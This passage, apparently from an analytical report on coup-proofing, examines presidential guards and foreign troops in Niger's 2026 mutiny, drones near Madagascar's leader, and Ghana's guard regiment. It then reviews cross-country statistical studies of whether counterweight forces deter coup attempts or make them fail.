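In Niger, the foreign ally played a larger part. The presidential guard had brought the country's military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tiani, to power in a 2023 coup, and it defended him in 2026. On the night of 28–29 August, soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the state television station and Airbase 101, which shares a site with the main airport of the capital, Niamey. State media spoke of "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). Many came from units fighting jihadist groups in the south-west.

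Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) reports that the presidential guard drove the attackers away from the palace and the television station, and that the attackers then fell back to the air base, where the guard and Russian troops wore them down until they surrendered. Ehigiator's *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace* (2026) reports that a security source gave the AFP news agency the same account of the fight at the palace. A resident near the palace said the shooting there had stopped by late Saturday morning.

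Retaking the base was harder, and the rebels held it for hours. Asadu (2026), in *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*, quotes the analyst Wassim Nasr as saying that the rebels outnumbered the guards sent against them. Nasr thought it was unclear who was in control until the Russians of Africa Corps, a defence ministry force with perhaps 200 to 300 personnel in Niger, stepped in. The Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger* (2026) attributes the remaining rebels' surrender mainly to heavy strikes by Russian drones that explode on impact.

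Niger's own army was less help. Some units hesitated, and one battalion reportedly refused to assault the base, according to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* (2026). Their commanders may have had no sympathy with the rebels and simply been waiting to see who would win. The rebels held the capital's main air base, which gave the commanders a reason to keep waiting.

The guard probably deserves most of the credit for keeping Tiani free, and Africa Corps much of the credit for ending the revolt. It is less clear whether the revolt would have succeeded without the Russians. The Egmont Institute notes that reinforcements for the rebels either met loyal troops on the road or set out too late, so the rebels might have run out of time anyway. Russia's ambassador was also keen to publicize his country's part in the victory. But the government publicly thanked Russia a week later, and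 no account describes the guard retaking the base alone.

The number of dead is uncertain. Africanews' *Niger blames France for inciting failed mutiny, Paris denies involvement* (2026) gives the foreign ministry's figure of three presidential guards killed and an AFP total of five dead, including civilians. If both figures are right, hardly any rebels died, but a diplomat told AFP that several had.

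Niger's defence minister avoided the word "coup" and described an outburst of bad temper among the troops. Three days later, Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) argued that the public evidence did not yet establish an organised plan to seize power. The choice of targets suggests there was one, as does a statement from the air base that, according to a report in allAfrica's *Nigeria*, declared that Tiani was no longer head of state and dissolved the constitution. If the statement is genuine, the event meets Powell and Thyne's test, because the soldiers were openly trying to remove the ruler. Some of them may still have set out only to protest, since the aims of a mutiny can grow during the night.

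### Foreign troops as guards

Foreign soldiers are often more willing than a ruler's own army to fire on rebels. The reluctance to fire on fellow soldiers that Singh described may explain why a battalion reportedly refused to attack the base in Niamey, but the Russians had no former classmates among the rebels. Nasr told Asadu that "it is easier to go full-blown on repression when it's a foreign force". Local plotters will also find foreigners hard to recruit.

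The drawback of relying on foreign troops is that another government decides whether they fight, as France's different choices in Gabon and Ivory Coast showed. The Russians in Niamey had their own reason to act because their headquarters was at the air base. According to the account in allAfrica's report, the rebels attacked them first, and Tiani formally requested help afterwards. If the rebels had left them alone, the Russians might have responded more slowly or not at all.

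Some foreign patrons have guarded the palace themselves. After French paratroopers put Léon M'ba of Gabon back in office, members of France's foreign intelligence service stayed to protect his palace, according to RANE's *The devious art of securing influence in Africa* (2016). One of them, Robert Maloubier, built a new presidential guard with the help of French policemen, marksmen and bodyguard trainers. Gabon was then France's main source of oil, so M'ba had good reason to think France would keep protecting him. But he would have had trouble refusing France anything important while its officers ran his guard.

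Tiani has looked for a second protector. Algeria sent four fighter jets to Niamey at his government's request just after the revolt. Algerian soldiers followed at the end of October, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Niger : après quatre Su-30 en août, Alger déploie des unités militaires* (2026), but they went to the north of the country, and an Algerian senator had said that their job was to protect economic installations rather than to fight a war. They are of limited use as palace guards because they would have a long way to travel if soldiers attacked Tiani again, and Algeria has not promised to use them to defend him.

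### Drones over Antananarivo

On the evening of 3 July 2026, two drones followed the convoy of Madagascar's leader, Colonel Michaël Randrianirina, through the Ivandry district of the capital, Antananarivo. His guards fired at them, and he reached home unhurt. The presidency said in a statement that the guards had "shot down" the drones, but also that the drones flew too high and escaped (Kunda 2026, *Madagascar claims president survived '3rd assassination attempt' on Friday*). A local journalist also reported that they escaped (Mandimbisoa R. 2026, *Ivandry : le cortège présidentiel suivi par des drones*).

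The authorities said that the drones might have carried explosives (Mehdiyev and Dönmez 2026) and described the incident as an attempt on Randrianirina's life. There is no public evidence of explosives. Randrianirina himself, however, said the next day that whoever flew the drones wanted to create panic and make the country look unstable. The operators may only have been filming him. The incident was not a coup attempt, since nobody claimed the presidency.

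Even so, the guards had to assume the worst, and they had few ways to respond. A palace guard protects the ruler by holding gates, roadblocks and stairwells, and making attackers fight for each one until help arrives. A drone flies over all of these, and its operator may be out of rifle range or out of sight. Firing rifles at a drone above a city also endangers the people below.

A drone can't take a ruler prisoner or make him read out a resignation, so plotters who used one would have to kill him and would still need troops to seize the capital. They would give up the advantages Matthews describes of holding the ruler captive, but they would no longer need to get past the guard.

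Defending against drones takes equipment and training that few bodyguards have. allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026) reported that by the morning after the shooting, soldiers in Antananarivo were using a jammer, which disrupts a drone's radio links. Russia had supplied it, and Africa Corps instructors had been training Malagasy soldiers, including members of the presidential guard, for six months. Randrianirina thanked Russia, said one jammer was not enough, and asked the public to tell him who in their neighbourhoods was launching drones.

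## What cross-country data show about coup attempts and their outcomes

A counterweight could protect a ruler by discouraging officers from attempting a coup or by making their attempts more likely to fail. Asking whether counterbalancing "works" doesn't distinguish between these two effects. Suppose officers attempt a coup in 4% of years and half of the attempts succeed. The ruler then has a 2% chance of losing power to a coup each year, and about an 18% chance over ten years. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 35% but officers keep trying as often as before, the ten-year risk falls to about 13%. The ruler still faces just as many attempts, though, and he could die in one that fails.

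Researchers have compared many countries over several decades to estimate how large each effect usually is, which cases such as Kenya and Morocco can't show. They often use Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts. Their results conflict, partly because they measure counterbalancing in different ways.

### Dividing up personnel or counting forces

Several studies use the effective number of forces, a formula that political scientists also apply to parties in a parliament. It takes each force's share of all armed personnel, squares the shares, adds them up and divides one by the total:

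effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A country with an army of 80,000, a gendarmerie of 15,000 and a presidential guard of 5,000 has shares of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The squares add up to 0.665, so the effective number is 1.50. If the same 100,000 people served in forces of 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000, the squares would add up to 0.38 and the effective number would be 2.63. A single army scores 1 and two equal forces score 2, so a country can score above 2 only if it has at least three forces and none is overwhelmingly large.

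De Bruin instead counts counterweights, using data on 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. In her data, a counterweight can be stationed no more than 60 miles from the capital, according to *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement* (2024) by Hwalmin Jin, a political scientist at the Korea Military Academy who used the same data.

The two measures treat a palace guard differently. If a country with one army of 99,000 gives its ruler a guard of 1,000, the effective number rises from 1.00 to 1.02, a change too small to matter in any statistical test, while De Bruin's count rises from zero to one. If a country has no guard but has an army of 70,000 and a marine corps of 30,000 on a distant coast, its effective number is 1.72. De Bruin would count no counterweights there, because the marines answer to the military command and couldn't reach the capital in time anyway.

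De Bruin's count better fits the argument that small forces can stop coups because someone near the palace has a reason to fight. But it measures strength more crudely, since a battalion of 1,000 and a militia of 30,000 each count as one. The effective number is the better measure if coups are mainly contests of size, or if the number of large organisations a plotter would have to win over matters most.

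### Whether officers attempt fewer coups

Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, concluded from a global sample of 4,695 country-years (one country observed for one year) between 1961 and 2000 that counterbalancing deters coup attempts. His more detailed results, as Jin reports them, only partially support that conclusion: countries with paramilitary forces had significantly fewer attempts, but the effective number of ground forces had no significant relationship with attempts. Powell's doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), also found that coup-proofing prevents coups, but it adds little independent support because it is the same author's work from the same year.

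Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) suspected that a linear test was missing a curved relationship. In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, they argued that dividing the armed forces lowers the risk of a coup attempt until there are about two equally strong organisations, and that dividing them further raises it again. Data covering 3,060 country-years from 1975 to 1999 supported this. By their account, the country that scores 1.50 in the example above would lower its risk by strengthening its smaller forces a little, but at 2.63 it would be past the safest point.

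Böhmelt and Pilster base the argument on polarisation and collective action. For example, a plotter who commands one of two equal forces knows exactly who will oppose him, and that his opponent is as strong as he is. If there are four equal forces, the other three could stop him together, but each would prefer to leave the fighting to the other two.

*When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) is the broadest test of what explains coup attempts. The three economists reviewed 42 studies and found that researchers had explained coups with about a hundred different factors and had never agreed on which ones to include in their models. With that much freedom, a researcher can usually find some combination that makes a favourite factor look important. Gassebner and colleagues therefore ran an extreme bounds analysis, with over three million regressions on monthly data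 for 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. Every regression included income, economic growth, democracy and the country's history of coups. They then added the factor they were testing and, in turn, every possible combination of up to three others, and looked at how often the factor's estimated effect kept the same sign.

They called a factor robust if at least 90% of the distribution of its estimates lay on one side of zero. For the effective number of forces, the figure was 50.6%, almost an even split, and the effect was statistically significant in only 1.1% of the regressions. When they compared each country only with itself at other times, the effect was significant in about a quarter of the regressions, but only 62% of the distribution lay on one side of zero. No other characteristic of the military was robust, but economic growth was. Powell, by contrast, had concluded that the military's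 characteristics mattered far more than the economy.

This is strong evidence against a large and regular effect, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. On average, one more effective force changed the monthly chance of a coup attempt by about 0.001 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.07. Officers attempted coups in very roughly 0.5% of all country-months, so the usual margin of two standard errors is compatible with an extra force cutting or raising the risk by up to about a quarter. Gassebner and colleagues warn that a factor can fail their test and still influence coups.

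De Bruin used her own measure and also found no reduction, although creating a new force had a separate effect in the following year. Gutmann, one of the three economists, wrote in his review of her book that his own research had left him "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups". He thought her findings agreed with his.

Coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer between 1950 and 2013. Albrecht (2015), in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, found that a ruler's risk of falling to a coup at some point during his time in office nevertheless stayed the same, even where he had taken elaborate precautions, so the decline is not evidence that coup-proofing worked. Coups could become rarer while this risk held steady because rulers were staying in office longer. If each ruler has a one-in-three chance of losing power in a coup, a country can expect three coups in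 sixty years with nine rulers, but only one with three rulers.

Albrecht also found that officers tended to strike either just after a change of ruler or after a very long period of rule, when the incumbent had become a lame duck. Coup-proofing seems to have kept rulers in power longer and stopped one coup from leading to the next, without removing officers' willingness to try. His results cover coup-proofing as a whole, so they don't show how much of that extra time in power came from guards rather than from purges or money.

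### Whether more attempts fail

The evidence that counterweights make coup attempts fail is better, though it depends heavily on one dataset. De Bruin found in 2018 that attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers with counterweights. Her 2020 book tested attempts and outcomes separately again and found the same results for both. A rough estimate from Matthews's figures is that the success rate falls from 58% to 42% with a presidential guard, which probably overstates the effect.

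Powell's results for outcomes depended on the measure in the same way as those for attempts. Coups succeeded less often in countries with paramilitary forces, but the effective number made no significant difference. Böhmelt and Pilster expected success to follow the same curve as attempts, but their data did not support this.

Powell studied coup attempts and their outcomes in one model because he expected a generous military budget to make attempts rarer but more likely to succeed. Officers would have less to complain about, but they would also be better equipped. A researcher who looked only at successful coups might see these effects cancel out and conclude that money was irrelevant. The same approach could give misleading results about counterbalancing if counterbalancing changed attempts and outcomes by different amounts.

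Who leads the coup also affects the outcome. Albrecht found that plotters succeeded more often when the central military leadership supported them, which agrees with Singh's finding about coups from the top. Studies of counterweights need to account for this, because a ruler may lose to his generals even with a guard, or defeat a few sergeants without one.

### Where the results conflict

| Study | Measure | Years | Fewer attempts? | More of them fail? |
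|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Effective number | 1961–2000 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Powell | Presence of paramilitaries | 1961–2000 | Yes | Yes |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Effective number, as a curve | 1975–1999 | Yes, up to about two equal forces | No clear effect |
| Gassebner and colleagues | Effective number, as a straight line | 1952–2011 | No clear effect | Not tested |
| De Bruin | Counterweights near the capital | 1960–2010 | No | Yes |

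The choice of measure explains most of the disagreement about outcomes (last column). The two studies that used the effective number found no clear effect on whether attempts succeed, while the two results based on identifying separate forces both showed more failures. Powell got different answers for the same period when he changed how he measured counterbalancing. This pattern would make sense if a coup's fate depends on whether some force near the palace will fight, rather than on how evenly the country has divided its soldiers. Matthews's finding that presidential guards prevented captures, while the total number of counterweights had no significant effect, also fits this explanation.

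The choice of measure explains less about the conflicting results for coup attempts. Powell found fewer attempts in countries with paramilitary forces, while De Bruin found no fewer in countries with counterweights, although many of the same organisations must appear in both datasets. Unlike a counterweight, a paramilitary force can be far from the capital or under the army's command, but it is hard to see why such forces would deter plotters better than independent ones near the palace. Data quality may explain part of the disagreement. Researchers before De Bruin relied largely on *The Military Balance*, an annual survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and Jin notes that scholars have questioned how consistently it records such forces across countries. Gutmann wanted De Bruin to compare results from the old and new measures, particularly for coup success, which would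 show how much of the disagreement comes from the data.

The difference between Böhmelt and Pilster's U-shaped curve and the flat result from Gassebner and colleagues may partly reflect the choice of model. Gassebner and colleagues tested only straight-line or logarithmic effects, and a straight line fitted to a U-shaped pattern can come out flat because the fall on one side offsets the rise on the other. This explanation works only if plenty of countries are on the rising side, with effective numbers well above two. If most are below two, as seems likely where one army dominates, a straight line should still slope downwards. Other researchers who used the effective number also had mixed results. According to the review by Gassebner and colleagues, Houle (2016) found no significant effect on attempts across 128 countries, while Bell and Sudduth (2015) found a modest reduction across 193.

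The samples also differ. Böhmelt and Pilster's data start in 1975, so they miss the 1960s, when coups were common in newly independent states. Gassebner and colleagues included rich democracies, where officers hardly ever attempt a coup whatever forces the government has. Such countries add observations but not much information about guards. No one can tell from the published results how much each difference matters, because the studies differ in measure, sample and model all at once.

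### Frightened rulers build more counterweights

Rulers don't acquire counterweights at random, which is a more basic problem for all of these comparisons. Suppose that half of all countries are dangerous for rulers, with a 10% chance of a coup attempt each year, and half are safe, with a 2% chance. Every ruler in a dangerous country builds a counterweight, which halves the risk to 5%, and no ruler in a safe country does. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that attempts are two and a half times as common in countries with counterweights, and may wrongly conclude that counterweights cause coup attempts.

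Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, tested whether the risk of a coup leads rulers to counterbalance. Their study is sometimes grouped with research on the reverse question, whether counterbalancing stops coups. They needed a measure of risk that did not rely only on recent coups. They pointed out that neither France nor Syria had experienced a successful coup for over thirty years, although no specialist thought the two were equally safe. France's institutions made coups almost unthinkable, while the Asad family worked hard to prevent them in Syria.

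One index of coup risk combined the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the political system and whether there had been a successful coup in the past ten years. It distinguished countries prone to coups from safer ones quite well. There was one coup or attempt every 195 years in the quarter of country-years with the lowest scores, compared with one every seven years in the quarter with the highest.

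Belkin and Schofer then compared this index with the level of counterbalancing in 124 countries between 1966 and 1986. They measured counterbalancing by the number of military and paramilitary organisations and the relative size of the paramilitaries, which differs from both the effective number and De Bruin's count. Each extra point of coup risk was associated with 0.296 more points of counterbalancing. This implies a difference of about 2.5 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, between the countries with the lowest and highest coup risk in the sample. Rulers at greater risk of a coup tended to build more counterweights, but not always.

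When Belkin and Schofer measured risk only by the number of recent coups, the relationship reversed, and countries with more coups had less counterbalancing. They thought this was because effective counterbalancing had prevented coups and so made endangered countries look safe, but they acknowledged that other explanations were possible. One is that officers who have just seized power may not want to divide the army that put them there. When Belkin and Schofer controlled for structural risk, military governments had less counterbalancing than civilian ones, which gives this explanation some support.

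Rulers may also counterbalance when they feel relatively safe. Officers can see a new guard as a threat to their own position, so a weak ruler may not dare to create one. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* examines how dictators manage to counterbalance when the military might retaliate, and stresses timing. If mostly strong rulers build counterweights, comparing rulers with and without them will make counterweights look more effective than they are. The two kinds of selection bias the results in opposite directions, and it is not obvious which is stronger.

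Researchers have mainly tried to address this by controlling for other causes of coups. Powell controlled for income, political instability and whether the military was in power, among other things, as did Böhmelt and Pilster. This accounts for the part of a ruler's fear that comes from those factors. Gassebner and colleagues also ran versions that compare each country only with itself, which removes permanent differences between countries such as France and Syria. Neither method helps much when the danger changes quickly. A ruler who hears of a plot in March and recruits a guard in April will look as if he became less safe after getting the guard.

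Imitation might offer another way to separate the effect of counterweights from the effect of fear. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster argue in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects* that rulers also look at how much counterbalancing there is in countries with similar institutions or a similar history of coups. Researchers could use cases where a ruler copied these peers regardless of how much danger he was in himself. But these peers face similar coup risks, so a change that frightens one ruler will often frighten the others at the same time.

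### Plotters attempt the coups that look promising

Studies of outcomes are also limited because they include only coups that somebody attempted. Suppose officers in a group of countries without guards devise 100 plots. Forty are strong, with a 75% chance of success, and sixty are weak, with a 25% chance. If the officers attempt them all, 45 succeed. Now suppose every ruler has a guard that reduces the strong plots' chances to 45% and makes the weak ones too hopeless to attempt. Of the forty attempts, 18 succeed. The guards have prevented 27 successful coups, but the success rate is 45% in both cases, so a study of outcomes alone would find no effect.

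Powell addressed this with a selection model, which has one equation for whether officers attempt a coup and another for whether the attempt succeeds. The model allows for unmeasured causes that affect both, such as a plotter's private knowledge that a key regiment is on his side. It works best when some factor influences whether officers attempt a coup but does not otherwise affect whether it succeeds. Such factors are hard to find because nearly anything that encourages plotters, like a riot or a sick president, also improves their chances. Without one, the estimates depend a good deal on the model's mathematical form.

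De Bruin did not find fewer coup attempts against rulers with counterweights, which makes her finding about outcomes somewhat more credible. If counterweights deterred many weak plots, there would be fewer attempts, and those that remained would be stronger on average. The attempts these rulers face are therefore probably not much stronger than others, unless new forces provoke about as many attempts as established ones prevent. De Bruin also found that counterweights affect outcomes even though stronger plots against these rulers, or more dangerous conditions in their countries, would tend to hide that effect.

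The more serious doubt about her result is that rulers with counterweights may be stronger politically. Her figures on military strength make weak armies an unlikely explanation, but these rulers may be more popular or better at choosing generals. Her case studies help address this doubt because they show guards fighting plotters in particular coups, which popularity alone would not explain.

De Bruin's finding on coup attempts needs more caution. If rulers create counterweights because they fear a coup, this could hide a real deterrent effect, as in the example of dangerous and safe countries. Nobody has shown convincingly that counterweights deter coup attempts, but the studies don't rule it out.

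### Coup-proofing as a hidden quantity

Jin thought the studies conflicted partly because each relied on a single visible sign of coup-proofing. He treated coup-proofing as a hidden quantity and estimated it from many imperfect signs using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from answers to many questions. He applied it to 76 countries from 1965 to 2005 (2,947 country-years) and left out long-standing democracies because their rulers had no need to protect themselves against coups.

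He used sixteen yes-or-no indicators. Eight concern security forces, such as whether there was a presidential guard, a militia or a counterweight near the capital. Six record whether civilians held various cabinet posts, and the other two are purges of officers and cuts in military spending. The chance of seeing indicator j in a given country and year is

exp[α(Θ + β)] / (1 + exp[α(Θ + β)])

where Θ is the country's level of coup-proofing that year, β is how common the indicator is in general, and α is how sharply it separates countries with high and low levels. Take an indicator with invented values of α = 1 and β = −2. A country in the middle of the scale, with Θ = 0, would have it 12% of the time. At 1.89, the highest level Jin estimated for any country and year, the figure would be 47%. The model finds the values of α, β and Θ that best fit all the indicators together, so Jin didn't have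 to decide in advance how much weight a guard should have compared with a purge.

Militarised police were common even in countries with little coup-proofing. Independent forces and counterweights near the capital were rare, and among the security forces they were the best signs of a high level of coup-proofing. Among authoritarian governments, monarchies had the highest average level of coup-proofing and military regimes the lowest.

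Jin then found that a one-point increase in a country's level went with a fall of 1.6 percentage points in its yearly chance of a coup attempt, or 2.8 points when he compared each country only with itself. The chance of a successful coup fell by similar amounts. After he allowed for democracy and income, however, only the effect on attempts remained statistically significant. De Bruin found the reverse, that counterweights affect outcomes but not attempts.

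The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jin measures whether a country had a successful coup in a given year, not whether an attempt succeeded once it was under way. A country can have fewer successful coups because officers attempt fewer, so his test cannot show whether attempts fail more often. His scale also covers much more than armed counterweights. A government full of civilian ministers gets a high score even without a guard, and a military regime gets a low one partly because officers sit in its cabinet. Powell found that military regimes face more coup attempts, as did Böhmelt and Pilster. Some of the effect Jin attributes to coup-proofing may therefore come from not having officers in government.

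Jin's estimates are much higher for Pakistan's civilian prime ministers, such as Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, than for generals such as Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. But Zia overthrew Bhutto in 1977, and the army removed another civilian, Nawaz Sharif, in 1999. Two coups can't refute an average over 76 countries, but they suggest that a high score can reflect who is in office more than how well he has protected himself.

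The results also depend on the choice of indicators. When Jin dropped three cabinet posts that have little to do with security, higher coup-proofing scores predicted fewer coups only in the models that compare each country with itself. He ran these tests mainly to check his scale, reasoning that a good measure of coup-proofing should predict fewer coups. A scale that passes this check may well be useful for other research, but using the same result as evidence that coup-proofing works would be partly circular.

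## Why creating a new force can provoke a coup

A ruler who sets up a second armed force usually leaves army officers worse off. The new unit needs money, weapons, barracks and good recruits, some of which would have gone to the army. The army also stops being the only armed organisation the ruler has to keep happy. Recruiting and training the new force takes months or years, so officers can see these losses coming and attempt a coup while the ruler is still poorly protected.

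A hypothetical example shows how a new force can change an officer's choice. Suppose he values a successful coup at 1, a failed one at −2 and life under the present ruler at 0. If a coup has an even chance of succeeding, attempting one is worth −0.5 to him, so he doesn't try. The ruler then announces a large guard regiment, and the officer expects his position to be worth −0.8 once it is ready. Attempting a coup before then is still worth −0.5, so it is now the better choice. If he waits until the guard is ready and the chance of success has fallen to 25%, a coup is worth −1.25, and he accepts the guard instead.

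The ruler in this example is in danger only while he is building the guard. He could reduce the danger by taking less from the army. The officer would not act if he expected −0.4 instead of −0.8. A promise to keep the guard small might achieve this, but officers have little reason to believe it because nothing would stop the ruler from enlarging the guard later. This commitment problem is like the one between plotters and guards, except that here the ruler cannot make a believable promise.

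De Bruin (2021) puts more emphasis on resentment in *6+1 Questions*. She says counterbalancing can breed resentment within the military and so provoke new coup attempts. Resentment and fear of the future are hard to tell apart in practice, but they suggest coup attempts would come at different times. Officers who resent a guard's privileges might attempt a coup at any time, whereas officers who fear what the guard will become have most reason to act early.

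### Coup attempts in the following year

De Bruin found in 2018 that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year, and she reports the same result in her book. Coup attempts are rare, so most new forces would not lead to one even if the increase were large. For example, doubling the odds would raise a 4% yearly chance of an attempt to just under 8%.

A ruler might reasonably accept that risk. In the earlier example, a ruler faces coup attempts in 4% of years, and half of them succeed without a guard, compared with 35% once the guard is ready. If the odds of an attempt double for one year while the guard is still useless, his chance of losing power that year rises by about 1.9 percentage points. Once ready, the guard lowers his yearly risk by 0.6 points, so it takes a little over three years to offset the added danger. A ruler who expects to be out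 of power by then would be better off not creating the guard.

The risk seems to depend on the type of force. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that new popular militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant relationship with it. One possible reason is that a militia challenges the army's claim to be the country's only army, and an intelligence service may be meant to watch the officers themselves. Militarised police take over riot control and rural policing, which many officers are probably glad to give up, and a presidential guard can be so small that it takes little from the army.

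These explanations are plausible, but the breakdown by type of force is weaker evidence than the overall result. Each of the four types has fewer cases, which makes a real effect harder to detect. So the lack of a significant effect for presidential guards doesn't mean that creating one is safe.

De Bruin also acknowledges that her data cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that rulers create new forces because a coup is already likely. The breakdown by type of force doesn't settle this. New intelligence services are associated with more coup attempts, which fits the reverse explanation, since a ruler who feared a coup would want to know who was plotting. But he would want protection for himself first, so if fear of a coup explained the whole pattern, one might expect it to be clearest for new presidential guards.

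### Ghana's guard regiment

Case histories sometimes record what the officers were afraid of, and Ghana's is unusually detailed. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (Baynham 1985) draws on interviews with Ghanaian officers, including some who had taken part in the February 1966 coup.

At independence in 1957, 209 of the 238 officers in Ghana's army were British. President Kwame Nkrumah later wrote that this made a coup unlikely, partly because British officers joining one would have caused trouble for Britain. But having British officers embarrassed Nkrumah, who wanted to lead the liberation of Africa, and he dismissed them all in September 1961. He survived a grenade attack in August 1962 and a shooting by a police constable in 1964. By then he did not trust the army, and he was building a separate security service under his own office.

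The President's Own Guard Regiment began in October 1960 as a largely ceremonial unit inside the army. After the grenade attack, Nkrumah ordered a second battalion. He put the regiment under his new security service in 1963 and formally detached it from army command in July 1965. Its commander, Colonel Zanlerigu, insisted that he took orders directly from Nkrumah. The chief of defence staff, Stephen Otu, protested that an army could not have two chains of command. Nkrumah dismissed Otu the same month he detached the regiment.

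The guard received Soviet armoured cars, field artillery and rifles, and special uniforms with knee-length boots. A leading plotter wrote that many regular soldiers lacked clothing and equipment. Another officer told Baynham that the regiment was "an empire within an empire".

By February 1966 Nkrumah's guard had about 1,200 men and 50 officers, but its second battalion had only two companies. Army officers had heard of plans for three to five battalions, so they had reason to think that they could still defeat the guard but might not be able to for much longer. The plotters attacked the new security units first. Baynham concludes that fear of being squeezed out of existence united the officers against Nkrumah more than anything else did.

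Africa Report (1966) gives the guard a smaller role, stressing the officers' professionalism and their belief that Ghana's politics and economy were deteriorating fast. Dowse, in *Military Police Rule*, doubts that a lack of resources was the main motive, because Ghana's army and police were not badly paid or equipped by African standards. He thinks the plotters acted mainly from fear that the guard would displace regular units in the president's favour, and from resentment of his interference in promotions and in the army's operations in the Congo. This is compatible with Baynham's argument, since officers can fear losing their position while still fairly well supplied. Coup leaders also have little reason to exaggerate this motive, because protecting their regiments is a less respectable justification for a coup than saving the country.

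The reverse explanation partly fits Ghana. Nkrumah expanded the guard because people had tried to kill him, and the government had accused an army captain of plotting against him as early as 1958. But the officers' accounts suggest that the guard then gave them another reason to act. Ghana also shows how much the result of a statistical test depends on the date researchers assign to a new force. The coup came more than five years after Nkrumah's government raised the regiment, but only seven months after he removed it from army command.

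### Mali, Sierra Leone and Cuba

De Bruin compares Ghana with three other countries whose rulers created new forces in the 1960s and early 1970s:

| Country and ruler | Years compared | New force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah | 1960–66 | Presidential guard | Fell to a coup in 1966 |
| Mali, Modibo Keïta | 1960–68 | Popular militia | Fell to a coup in 1968 |
| Sierra Leone, Siaka Stevens | 1968–74 | Paramilitary police | Survived |
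| Cuba, Fidel Castro | 1959–65 | Paramilitary police | Survived |

In Mali, young officers under Lieutenant Moussa Traoré seized power in November 1968. Baynham says they wanted to curb Keïta's militia. He mentions similar motives behind coups in Algeria in 1965 and Congo-Brazzaville in 1968, and in Peru and Venezuela in 1948. In Algeria, President Ben Bella had been forming a people's militia when Colonel Boumedienne overthrew him. These cases fit De Bruin's result for militias, but Baynham listed only armies that had resisted, so his examples cannot show how many militias met no resistance.

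Mali's militia and Ghana's guard were very different organisations, but army officers saw both as possible replacements for the army. Nkrumah also had secret plans for a militia of his own, and his new intelligence officers spied on the army. One officer told Baynham that he and his colleagues had to watch what they said over a beer. The army in Ghana therefore objected to much more than a new presidential guard. Paramilitary police are less likely to look like a second army, because they can be well armed and stationed in the capital without taking away the army's main job, its regiments or its leading place in parades.

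But Stevens and Castro had other advantages. Castro came to power in 1959 at the head of a guerrilla army that replaced the old regime's, so his senior officers owed their positions to the revolution. Stevens survived a coup attempt in 1971 and brought in soldiers from neighbouring Guinea to protect him. Four cases are too few to tell how much the choice of police helped. Sierra Leone suggests that the same army can resist counterbalancing at one time and give way at another. *The Colonial Roots of Structural Coup-Proofing* (Mehrl and Choulis, 2021) cites the country's 1967 coup, the year before Stevens took office, as an example of an army successfully resisting it.

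### Building after a failed coup

Timing may explain part of that difference. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Artem Kyzym of the University of Gothenburg argues that dictators are more likely to counterbalance after a failed coup attempt. A failed attempt exposes some of the ruler's enemies and gives him an excuse to purge others. The remaining officers may be too disorganised, or too anxious to look loyal, to object to a new force. In the invented example, if the coup's chance of success fell from 50% to 35%, attempting one would be worth −0.95 to the officer, so he would accept the guard and the smaller expected loss of 0.8.

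Kyzym tested the argument with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in countries that had a failed coup with the change over the same period in countries that did not. Suppose the average number of counterweights rises from 1.0 to 1.6 in the first group and from 1.0 to 1.2 in the second. The estimated effect of a failed coup is then 0.4, the first group's rise of 0.6 minus the second group's rise of 0.2. This comparison removes the effect of permanent differences between the countries, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the failed coups.

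He found a statistically significant but moderate increase in counterbalancing after failed coups, and he illustrates how it happens with Sierra Leone and Turkey. De Bruin's finding is the most obvious threat to this result. If officers attempted a coup because the ruler had already begun to build a new force, some of the later increase would be the ruler completing his original plan.

Kyzym's result also makes De Bruin's harder to interpret. If rulers create new forces after failed coups, and countries that have had one coup attempt are likely to have another, new forces will often appear shortly before an attempt without having caused it. Rulers do seem to choose these moments, but this doesn't show that creating a force is safe then, because some rulers may be frightened enough to accept the risk.

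### Gendarmeries left by France

Some rulers inherited a counterweight and so did not have to create one. France policed its colonies with gendarmes and other paramilitaries, many of them recruited locally. Colonial governments could rely on Paris to protect them, so these forces were not meant to prevent coups, but after independence the new rulers could use them against their own armies. According to Mehrl and Choulis, the armies were poorly placed to object because they had few experienced African officers and Europeans still led many of their units.

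Mehrl and Choulis tested this with De Bruin's data on 65 developing countries from 1960 to 2010. They looked at whether a country had at least two counterweights, since the average was 1.13. Former French colonies were three to seven percentage points more likely than other countries to have at least two. The gap rose to about twelve points when they compared countries that were similar in other respects. Their model gives Ivory Coast a 73% chance of having at least two counterweights at independence, compared with 45% if Britain had colonised it.

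Mehrl and Choulis compare Ivory Coast with neighbouring Ghana, where Britain had never set up a gendarmerie. Nkrumah had to create his counterweight from scratch, and later Ghanaian governments largely gave up on the idea. Mehrl and Choulis also argue that former British colonies had more local officers, who were better able to defend the army's interests. This fits Ghana less well, because it had only 29 local officers at independence, and most of the officers serving in 1966 must have been commissioned after the British had begun to leave.

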